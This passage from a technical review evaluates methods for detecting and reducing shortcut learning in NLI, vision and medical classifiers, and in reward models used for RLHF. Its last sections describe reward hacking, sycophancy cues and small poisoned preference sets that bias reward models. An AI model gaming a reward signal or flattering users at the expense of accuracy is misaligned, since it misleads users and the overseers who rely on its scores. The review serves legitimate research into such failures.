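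Language models make it easier to write varied examples, and several recent methods use them for this. Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), starts from the pairs of neighbouring words that best predict a label. A language model then makes a small change to the premise that gives the sentence pair a different label, and several other models check whether the change is natural and the new label correct. The hypothesis stays the same, so its predictive words now appear with more than one label. But the instructions allow changes only to the subject, action or setting, so the edits may have the same narrow coverage that Joshi and He criticise.

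*CoBA* (2025) allows larger changes. It breaks a text into subject-relation-object triples, alters some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the result. It also reports that examples generated to counter one model's biases may not help another model. *SALAD* (2025) combines machine-written edits with contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent some examples similarly and others differently.

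The quality of such edits depends on whether their labels are right. A wrong label is especially harmful in this kind of data because there are few other examples of the same combination to outweigh it. *UNMASK* gives an idea of the error rate, although it uses the edits to test models, not to train them. GPT-4o edits an NLI pair to remove a suspected cue while keeping the label. A program then checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks that the relationship between the sentences is the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

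In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label, so the true rate is plausibly between about 88% and 97%. Qwen3-32B by itself agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 pairs, but those pairs came from a dataset chosen for disagreement between people, so its usual accuracy is probably higher. Neither figure measures how reliable a language model is when it has to *change* the label, as most augmentation requires.

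Testing a model with edited examples before adding data could also save work. *UNMASK* selected ten patterns that predict a label in MNLI. Removing the pattern had the expected effect on BERT for nine of them and on RoBERTa for six. One pattern, an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly associated with contradiction but failed the test for both models, so new examples aimed at it would probably have achieved little.

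Correct labels don't guarantee unbiased data, either. In Proebsting and Poliak's study, most of the labels on GPT-4's sentence pairs were correct, but nearly all of them could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Machine-written examples therefore need a partial-input test as well as a label check.

### Inserting the cue at random

For some visual cues, a program can make the new examples. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues inserted black frames or rulers at random into training photos of skin lesions, regardless of whether the lesion was malignant. They call this *targeted data augmentation*.

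If a share *q* of the images in a class already have frames, inserting a frame into each image with probability *p* raises the share to *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. With *p* = 0.5, the shares in the hand-labelled sample would rise from 26% to 63% for malignant cases and from 5% to 53% for benign ones. A frame is then a much weaker cue, but it still predicts the label slightly. The difference between the classes disappears only at *p* = 1, which leaves no images without frames to train on.

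They trained each network once at each setting and tested it with frames that had not been in the training data. These are the results for *p* = 0 (ordinary training) and *p* = 0.5:

| Network and inserted object | Flip rate | F1 on original images | F1 with the object inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6% → 0.7% | 88% → 88% | 52% → 87% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7% → 4.1% | 87% → 79% | 74% → 73% |
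| ViT, frame | 66.6% → 2.1% | 89% → 90% | 32% → 87% |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9% → 1.2% | 90% → 89% | 85% → 89% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3% → 2.1% | 88% → 89% | 77% → 82% |
| ViT, ruler | 2.5% → 0.5% | 89% → 80% | 87% → 80% |

The method worked very well for frames on DenseNet and ViT. But EfficientNet changed fewer answers without classifying framed images any better, and it did 8 points worse on ordinary ones. ViT had a similar problem with rulers. The increase in errors was not negligible in those two cases, though Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe it that way. ViT's flip rate for rulers also rose to 3.9% at *p* = 0.75, which contradicts their statement that the method lowered the rate at every setting.

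In a second experiment, they inserted glasses into photos of faces, because glasses were nearly eight times as common on men as on women in the training data. All three networks then changed fewer answers when glasses appeared. At settings up to *p* = 0.75, their F1 scores on the original photos fell by less than a point.

Random insertion only works if somebody has identified the cue and can reproduce it. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023) try to avoid both requirements, and to work without any bias-conflicting examples. They train one network on the task in the ordinary way, so it learns the shortcut. A second network then alters each image so that a classifier can't tell its class, while preserving everything the first network didn't use. A final classifier trains on both the original and the altered images, so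 it has to find other features in the altered ones.

Duboudin and colleagues report success on digits whose colour always matched the class in training, but their test digits all have the same neutral colour. This tests whether the classifier has learned the shapes, but not whether it would follow a misleading colour. Bissoto and colleagues' experiments with planted squares showed that those two results can differ greatly. The final classifier still trains on the original images, so using the colour still helps it fit the training data.

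### Learning the task or learning the test

After a developer adds examples modelled on a challenge set, a high score on that set is weak evidence that the model has learned the task. The model may just recognise the format, as ESIM may have done with the phrase "and false is not true" in the inoculation experiment.

A better check is to test the model on another team's dataset. McCoy and colleagues tested their augmented BERT on comparisons from one, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which don't occur in HANS. Where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Where the shortcut gives the right answer, accuracy stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues think the gains differed because most HANS sentences are short. BERT had learned something about word order that carried over to new sentences, but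 mainly to short ones.

Added examples teach the task to the extent that the model also improves on constructions, sources and lengths they didn't cover, without a similar decline on examples where the cue gives the right answer. This is most likely when the added examples are varied, include every label for each new pattern, and draw on abilities the model already has. If they all share a template or a label, the model can learn that template or label instead, as it did with the passives. Developers should therefore set aside some kinds of conflicting example before adding data, and use them only for testing.

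## Does changing the training procedure help?

A developer who suspects a shortcut can also leave the data alone and change the training procedure. Some methods make the cue useless during training, and others penalize errors more heavily on examples that conflict with the cue. Most methods need someone to identify the bias first, and several need a label for the cue on every training example.

### Product of experts

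*Product of experts* trains the main model alongside a bias-only model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. It adds the two models' log-probabilities for each label and turns the sums back into probabilities:

*p*(*y*) = softmax(log *p*_bias(*y*) + log *p*_main(*y*)).

The loss depends on this combined prediction. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model by itself.

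Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three labels a probability of one third. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias-only model's:

| Bias-only model's probability for the true label | Loss | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model (ordinary training) | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 (bias-aligned example) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 (bias-conflicting example) | 3.00 | 0.95 |

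The last column is one minus the combined probability of the true label, which measures how strongly the example raises the main model's score for that label during training. In ordinary training, both examples would have the same effect at this stage. With the bias-only model, the conflicting example has 9.5 times the effect of the aligned one, so learning concentrates on the conflicting examples.

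Learning the cue also does little to reduce the main model's loss. In MNLI, 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word come from contradiction pairs. If the bias-only model predicts "contradiction" with a probability of 76% for these hypotheses, the combined prediction matches the true rate on average before the main model has learned anything about negation. The main model can reduce the loss further only by distinguishing the contradictions from the other pairs, which requires the premise.

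This method works only if the bias-only model has learned the cue and little else. If it has also learned the intended task, training does less to teach that task to the main model. The main model may also do slightly worse on an ordinary test set, where the cue it ignores still predicts the label.

*Debiased focal loss* also uses the bias-only model, but down-weights examples more directly. It multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − *p*_bias)^γ, where *p*_bias is the bias-only model's probability for the true label. With γ = 2, the aligned example in the table gets a weight of 0.01 and the conflicting one gets 0.90.

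Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared several such methods on BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. Some of their bias-only models received hand-chosen features of word overlap. Others were a very small version of BERT that saw the whole input, on the assumption that a model that small would learn mainly the shortcuts. These are some of the results on the HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong, averaged over five training runs:

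| Training | Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 39% ± 19 | 7% ± 3 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 65% ± 5 | 17% ± 2 |
| Product of experts | Small BERT | 73% ± 7 | 27% ± 5 |
| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 67% ± 10 | 28% ± 7 |
| Debiased focal loss | Small BERT | 74% ± 6 | 58% ± 10 |

All four versions improved on ordinary training, and the small BERT did at least as well as the hand-chosen features. So these methods can sometimes work without anyone identifying the bias. But the table leaves out the entailed HANS pairs, so some of the gain may come from the models answering "non-entailment" more often.

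### An adversarial head

*Adversarial training* tries to remove the cue from the model's internal representation. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, applied it to hypothesis-only cues. They start from a task that such cues can't solve, which is to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. By Bayes' rule,

log *p*(*P* | *y*, *H*) = log *p*(*y* | *P*, *H*) + log *p*(*P* | *H*) − log *p*(*y* | *H*),

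where *P* is the premise, *H* the hypothesis and *y* the label. They treat the middle term as a constant and give the last one an adjustable weight α, so training maximises

log *p*(*y* | *P*, *H*) − α log *p*(*y* | *H*).

The first term rewards the model for finding the right label from both sentences. The second penalises it if the label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

A second *head*, a small classifier that sees only the model's encoding of the hypothesis, estimates that penalty by learning to predict the label. The correction signal from this head reaches the encoder with its sign reversed, so the head gets better at finding cues while the encoder learns to hide them.

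The first test of the adversarial head used artificial data in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and got 50% on a test set without it. Adding the adversarial head raised accuracy to 100% at strong settings but left it at 50% at weak ones.

On real data the gains were much smaller. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other datasets. Scores rose on nine of them, by 2 points or less on eight and by 6.5 points on SPR, the template-based dataset with strong hypothesis cues of its own. The same models lost between 0.2 and 2.3 points on SNLI. For most of the 12 datasets, the researchers chose the settings using labelled examples from that dataset, which a developer preparing for unfamiliar data wouldn't have.

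The method should help most on tests with few hypothesis cues, but the evidence is mixed. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 40.5% on a diagnostic set whose makers had tried to avoid such cues, but fell from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard part of SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails.

Another version pairs hypotheses with random premises and trains the encoder to make the label hard to predict from these mismatched pairs. It gained 31 points on one dataset but lost 12 on the hard part of SNLI. One setting lowered the score on SNLI itself by 50 points, so the method is hard to recommend.

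The cue may remain in the representation even when the head can no longer predict the label. Belinkov and colleagues warn that a poorly trained head may miss it.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

If the cue has a label on every training example, a developer can train for the worst group directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest of the group losses:

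min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*.

Suppose one model misclassifies 1% of the aligned Waterbirds images and 40% of the conflicting ones, while a second misclassifies 5% of every group. Since 95% of the images are aligned, the first model's average error is about 3% and the second's is 5%. Selecting by average error would favour the first model, while selecting by worst-group error would favour the second.

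Sagawa and colleagues introduced this version of the method along with the Waterbirds dataset. They update the model on all groups at every step and give more weight to groups whose loss has been high, because training only on the current worst group would be unstable. Models also tend to do worse on new images from small groups than on the training images, so the method can add *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is an adjustable constant. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

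Group DRO needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early. Without it, a large network can memorise the rare images, which leaves almost no training loss in any group for the method to reduce. With the same kind of penalty, ordinary training fitted the large groups and did poorly on the small ones, but Group DRO discourages this because it minimises the loss of the worst-performing group.

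On Waterbirds, there is little evidence that Group DRO beats balancing the data. *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for Group DRO, less than a point above what Idrissi and colleagues got from subsampling. Group DRO's advantage was larger on MNLI, where subsampling discards nearly all the sentence pairs.

Group DRO protects only the groups it is given. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population divided into groups has at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training would already have been an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or Group DRO can choose a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers, but it does mean that a good worst-group score is weak evidence of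 how well the model does on a group nobody labelled.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs no cue labels for the training data. The developer first trains a weak model, for example by stopping early, and collects the training examples it gets wrong. If the weak model relied on the shortcut, most of these examples should be bias-conflicting. The developer then trains a second model on data in which they appear more often.

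On Waterbirds, a first model that used only the background would misclassify exactly the 240 conflicting images. Repeating each of them 20 times would give 4,800 conflicting images beside the 4,555 aligned ones, and the background would no longer predict the label. In practice, the first model's mistakes would also include images that are mislabelled or hard to classify. If the first model trained for too long, it would memorise the training images and make no mistakes to repeat.

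So the developer has to decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. These choices usually depend on validation data with group labels. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) points out that methods that infer groups still need labelled validation groups to specify which biases to address.

Without such labels, JTT can reduce worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it on records of patients hospitalised with acute coronary syndrome, where some age and gender groups are small. They chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, ignoring the groups. Ordinary training reached 93.3% worst-group accuracy, and JTT scored substantially lower. A related method that retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples also did worse than ordinary training. The paper promotes a competing method, so an independent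 check would be useful.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Deep Feature Reweighting* also needs little compute. It takes an ordinarily trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method relies on the hypothesis, mentioned by LaBonte and colleagues, that the network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives the background too much weight in its predictions.

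This method requires group labels only for the small balanced set, preferably made up of images the network hasn't trained on. According to Delzer and Bender, the method's inventors got results similar to Group DRO's with a set a quarter the size of the original training data.

As before, choosing when to stop the retraining requires validation data with group labels. The balanced set can't have more images per group than the smallest group has. Two cues instead of one would create more groups, and the smallest could be tiny.

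### Eight conflicting images per group

Most published tests of these methods use datasets with at least a few dozen conflicting examples and a validation set that covers every group well. Delzer and Bender tested them under harder conditions. For four of their five image tasks, they made training sets of 800 images in which the cue agreed with the label in 98% of one or both classes. The rare groups had 8 training images each, and 2 in the validation set of 200. The cues were background brightness, watermark visibility, a person's gender, and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals. The fifth task used real images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of development but doesn't define it.

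They trained a ResNet-18 on each training set in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it. Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on explaining a network's decisions:

- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the cue. It replaces each image's value along that direction with the average for images without the cue.
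- *RR-ClArC* finds the same direction, but continues training with a penalty whenever moving along it would change the output.
- *CFKD* generates an altered version of each image that changes the network's answer. If a teacher says that the right answer hasn't changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The table averages their results over all nine training sets, using the true cue labels where a method needs them:

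| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine training sets. But Bender helped develop CFKD, and the experiment gave it an advantage because the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data. A developer who had such data could train on it directly. The method would be more useful with a real expert, but the expert would have to judge thousands of images, since the researchers generated four altered versions of each original.

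Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, retrained the layer on images the network had already seen, usually 32 in total. The network already classified almost all of these correctly, so there was hardly any loss to learn from. On the follicle images, which provided 93 per group, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Delzer and Bender also used group DRO in an unusual way, to correct a network that had already learned the shortcut instead of training one from scratch.

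With the true cue labels, only P-ClArC improved both average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy on all nine training sets, and some of its gains were less than a percentage point. On one of the two tissue datasets, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8% on one version of the watermark task.

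The tiny validation groups probably explain some of this inconsistency. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky prediction can decide which version of a model the developer keeps. Some methods did better with imperfect cue labels than with the true ones, which suggests that chance played a large part.

Those imperfect labels came from a program that groups images by which parts influenced the network's prediction. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine training sets. In the face photographs, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. On the follicle images, using the program's labels instead of the true ones lowered Group DRO's average group accuracy from 79.2% to 73.5%. Methods that need cue labels are therefore hard to apply when nobody has recorded the cue.

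### Reversing the correlation in medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used larger datasets and a slightly weaker correlation, with the cue agreeing with the label in 95% of the training images. Their three tasks were telling low digits from high ones, where the cue was stroke thickness; finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex; and finding deposits called drusen in retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial image filter.

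They combined two kinds of remedy. *Rebalancing* repeated the rare combinations of label and cue, while the other methods changed the training objective. One of these added an adversarial head that tried to predict the cue. The rest split the representation into one part for the task and another for the cue, and penalised statistical dependence between them. They measured this dependence with distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the two parts.

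The most demanding test reversed the correlation, so the cue pointed to the wrong answer in 95% of images. The first three columns below give the AUROC on this test. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 50%. The last three columns show how accurately a simple classifier could read the cue from the part of the representation used for the task. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier could not detect the cue.

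| Training | Digits | X-rays | Retina | Cue readable, digits | Cue readable, X-rays | Cue readable, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversarial head | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| – with rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| – with rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
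| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| – with rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| – with rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with distance correlation was the most consistent method. It had or tied for the best score on all three tasks. They also recommend combining changes to the data with changes to training in general, but their results only partly support this. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone raised the AUROC from 46 to 84. Adding distance correlation raised it to 85, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Rebalancing didn't improve the mutual-information method, and adding an adversarial head to rebalancing lowered the X-ray score from 84 to 72. The combination helped most clearly on the retinal scans, where the score rose from 90 to 98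 and varied much less between runs.

The methods helped more when the correlation was stronger. For the digits, no method was much better than ordinary training when the correlation was 85% or weaker. At 95%, most gained about 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. A developer whose dataset has a mild bias may therefore gain little from a complicated training objective.

Rebalancing worked much better here than last-layer retraining did in Delzer and Bender's study, although both methods rely on a balanced selection of examples. One likely reason is that 5% of a large dataset contains far more conflicting images than the 8 per group in their study.

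### When the bias is easier to find after debiasing

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether better HANS scores meant that their debiased BERT models had lost the bias. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the model's internal representation of a sentence pair whether all the hypothesis words appear in the premise. Half of the probe's examples had full overlap.

They measured how easily the probe could extract this information by its *compression*:

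*C* = bits needed to send the answers without the representation / bits needed with it.

A compression of 1 means that the representation does not help. Compression was 1.4 for BERT with random weights, 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 for BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the debiased models. Ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it easier still. For the subsequence shortcut, the models that improved most on HANS tended to show the largest increases in compression, with a correlation of 0.63.

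Debiasing can work without erasing the cue. A probe shows that the information is available to the model's final layer, but not how that layer uses it. When Müller and Berens combined MMD with rebalancing, a probe could predict the thickness of a digit's strokes with 98% accuracy, compared with 80% after ordinary training, but the AUROC on the reversed test rose from 88 to 97. On the X-rays, a probe could predict the patient's sex about equally well after rebalancing (67%) and with an adversarial head (69%), but the AUROC was 84 with rebalancing and 64 with the adversarial head.

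Word overlap is also a necessary feature, as Joshi and colleagues argued. To handle "The doctor was paid by the actor" correctly, a model has to detect that the words match before it can determine who paid whom, so a better model might well represent overlap more clearly.

A less favourable explanation is that the model may have learned to recognise high overlap and answer "non-entailment", the reverse of the old shortcut. Such a model would also improve on the HANS pairs where the old shortcut is wrong, and overlap would be easy to extract from it. Scores on the entailed HANS pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

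The finding does count against any claim that these methods remove bias from a model's representation. If another developer trained a new final layer on that representation using biased data, the layer could easily learn the shortcut again. But finding out whether a given model relies on the cue still requires testing its behaviour.

### Naming the shortcut in the prompt

In *inoculation prompting*, developers fine-tune a language model on prompts that include an instruction to use the shortcut, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction is meant to account for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The method is unrelated to inoculation by fine-tuning, which is a diagnostic test.

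In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4. They selected training data in which every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0 to 2. Each prompt listed the topics the review mentioned, which made the cue easy to find. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, with an added instruction to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score.

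At test time, they removed the instruction and reversed the correlation, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. A model that had learned the shortcut would do badly. Over at least ten training runs, the model trained with the best instruction did much better than the one trained without any, and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. It also did much better than the original Llama model, so the training had taught it something useful about scoring reviews.

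Like the bias-only model in product of experts, the instruction supplies the shortcut during training, and the developer removes it afterwards. But this training set had no conflicting examples, since mentioning ambiance perfectly separated the high scores from the low ones. Group DRO and last-layer retraining couldn't have worked on it, because the groups they need would have been empty. Llama could presumably already recognise praise and complaints before the fine-tuning, so it had an alternative to the shortcut. A network trained from scratch wouldn't have that alternative, and couldn't read the instruction either.

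The instruction has to name the right cue. Of the six instructions Wichers and colleagues tried, the more specific ones worked better. Instructions that named an unrelated cue, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. In a separate experiment where food was the real cue and the prompts didn't list the topics, inoculation prompting again did significantly better than the alternatives they tried.

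A developer can partly predict which instruction will work by giving each one to the model before fine-tuning and measuring how strongly the model then shows the bias. For the reviews, this measurement had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the instruction protected the model. In the other experiments where the correlation could be measured, it was between 0.57 and 0.69. The check failed for a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, because none of the instructions changed its behaviour before fine-tuning.

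Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change how well it works. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues tried to keep a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. The training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. A developer who uses this method should therefore try several wordings and repeat the reversed test for each, using examples set aside for choosing between them.

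## Do reward models and AI judges rely on such biases?

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers. Developers use one when no program can check whether an answer is good, as with advice or explanations. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people choose the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. The usual assumption is that

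P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply that people would choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A reward model is trained in the ordinary way, so it can learn a cue just as a classifier can. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A model given only the lengths would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Part of that bonus may be justified, since longer answers often contain more useful detail.

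### Why reliance matters more here

A classifier only labels the inputs it gets, but developers use a reward model's scores to train a second model, the *policy*, to write high-scoring answers. They usually add a penalty of strength β for moving the policy away from the original model, called the *reference policy*. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

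With β = 0.1, the bonus of 0.41 would multiply the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by about 58. The policy may also write answers unlike any in the preference data, where nobody has checked the scores. Getting high scores without giving better answers is called *reward hacking*.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with InfoRM, a reward model designed to filter out irrelevant information. InfoRM's scores diverged from the policy's accuracy during training, and the share of math problems the policy solved fell from an average of 67% before training to 48% at the end.

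### Tests for length

The simplest test compares a reward model's scores with the lengths of the answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between the two for a standard reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Yet the preferred answers in the model's training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 707.

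So the model didn't simply copy an average preference for length. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the model relies on length, because the longer answers in the benchmark may also be better.

The direction of length bias can differ between tasks. Yang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave longer mathematical solutions lower scores. They looked only at solutions labelled as preferred, so differences in quality are a less likely explanation. However, the longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

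### Tests for agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. To test for it, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in a preference dataset. They varied how often the phrase appeared in the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. They measured how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, first on unedited test pairs and then with the phrase added to every rejected answer.

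These are the results with 80% of the data contaminated. DIR is their own method, explained below.

| Phrase in the preferred answer | Standard, unedited | Standard, phrase added | DIR, unedited | DIR, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

When the phrase usually marked the preferred answer, adding it to rejected answers lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.7 points. When it usually marked the rejected answer, the same edit raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The effect reversed when the planted correlation did, which is good evidence that the model relied on the phrase.

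Yang and colleagues tested a stronger correlation by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They started from a language model already trained to use the phrase. In the test data, they added the phrase to each answer with a probability of 30%, whether it was preferred or rejected. The standard reward model was 59.2% accurate, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model trained and tested on clean data.

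That is about as large a drop as the phrase could cause. If the phrase was inserted independently in each answer, 42% of the test pairs had it in exactly one answer. A model that always chose that answer would get half of those pairs right. With 70.6% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 62%.

Both experiments test reliance on a fixed phrase. A reward model that doesn't rely on the phrase could still give high scores to answers that endorse a user's false belief.

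A small number of examples can create such a bias. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added about 500 pairs, 0.7% of the training data, whose answers differed only in bold formatting, with the bold version labelled as preferred. The standard reward model then favoured the bold version in 89% of test pairs.

### Causal edits and tied pairs

One remedy is to add training pairs that separate quality from everything else. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this without naming the cues. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter in an answer, such as accuracy or relevance. It then makes two kinds of pair:

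- *Causal pairs.* The language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, for instance by adding a factual error. The better version counts as preferred.
- *Tied pairs.* A program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the correct label is a tie.

The tied pairs are there because an edit can change more than intended. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so causal pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour length. In a tied pair, the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the longer one is not preferred.

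If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tied pair is

−½ [log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*)].

It is lowest at *d* = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at *d* = 2. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, so that training concentrates on informative examples.

A reward model could fit the tied pairs by learning to recognise irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, while still favouring longer answers among the relevant ones. So the method needs testing on relevant answers that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.

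Most of the published gains are on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table compares Crome with a standard reward model and RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. The last two columns give Crome's lead over RRM on two of the benchmark's four categories.

| Starting model | Standard | RRM | Crome | Lead, safety | Lead, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
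| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | +10.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | +9.9 | +4.3 |

Crome had the best average for all three models, with the most consistent gains on safety. But a better score here doesn't show that a model relies less on cues. reWordBench comes closer to testing that, using changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing answers or adding irrelevant text. With Gemma-2-9B and a version of the method that compares two answers directly, Crome beat the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

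Crome's accuracy still fell by 19.8% of its starting value on the altered answers, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome is therefore only slightly less sensitive to the alterations, and most of its lead over RRM on reWordBench comes from being more accurate to begin with.

Srivastava and colleagues also had Gemma-2-9B write several answers to each of 2,985 prompts and let each reward model choose one, a procedure called *best-of-N*. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answers. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, and the rest were ties. This is better evidence of usefulness, because a larger N gives a reward model more chances to pick an answer that exploits a flaw. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases.

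### Penalising information about the cue

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, requires the developer to name the cue. It adds a penalty for any information about the cue in the reward model's internal representation. For length, a small classifier looks at the difference *h* between the representations of the two answers and guesses whether the preferred one is longer. The penalty is

E[log *q*(*b* | *h*)] − E[log *q*(*b*′ | *h*)],

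where *b* is the true label ("longer" or "shorter"), *b*′ is the label of a randomly chosen pair, and *q* is the probability the classifier gives to a label. If the labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the true one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. With a perfect classifier of this kind, the penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between the cue and the representation.

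The classifier and the reward model train against each other, like the adversarial head and the encoder in the method of Belinkov and colleagues.

DIR lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, although the paper's title uses the word "eliminating". Some correlation may be legitimate, but this drop alone doesn't show that DIR removed much of the bias. The test with the planted phrase gives stronger evidence of a reduction. At the 70% setting, adding the phrase lowered DIR's accuracy by 1 point, compared with 6.7 points for the standard model. At the other two settings, it raised DIR's accuracy by about 4 points, so the phrase still affected DIR's scores.

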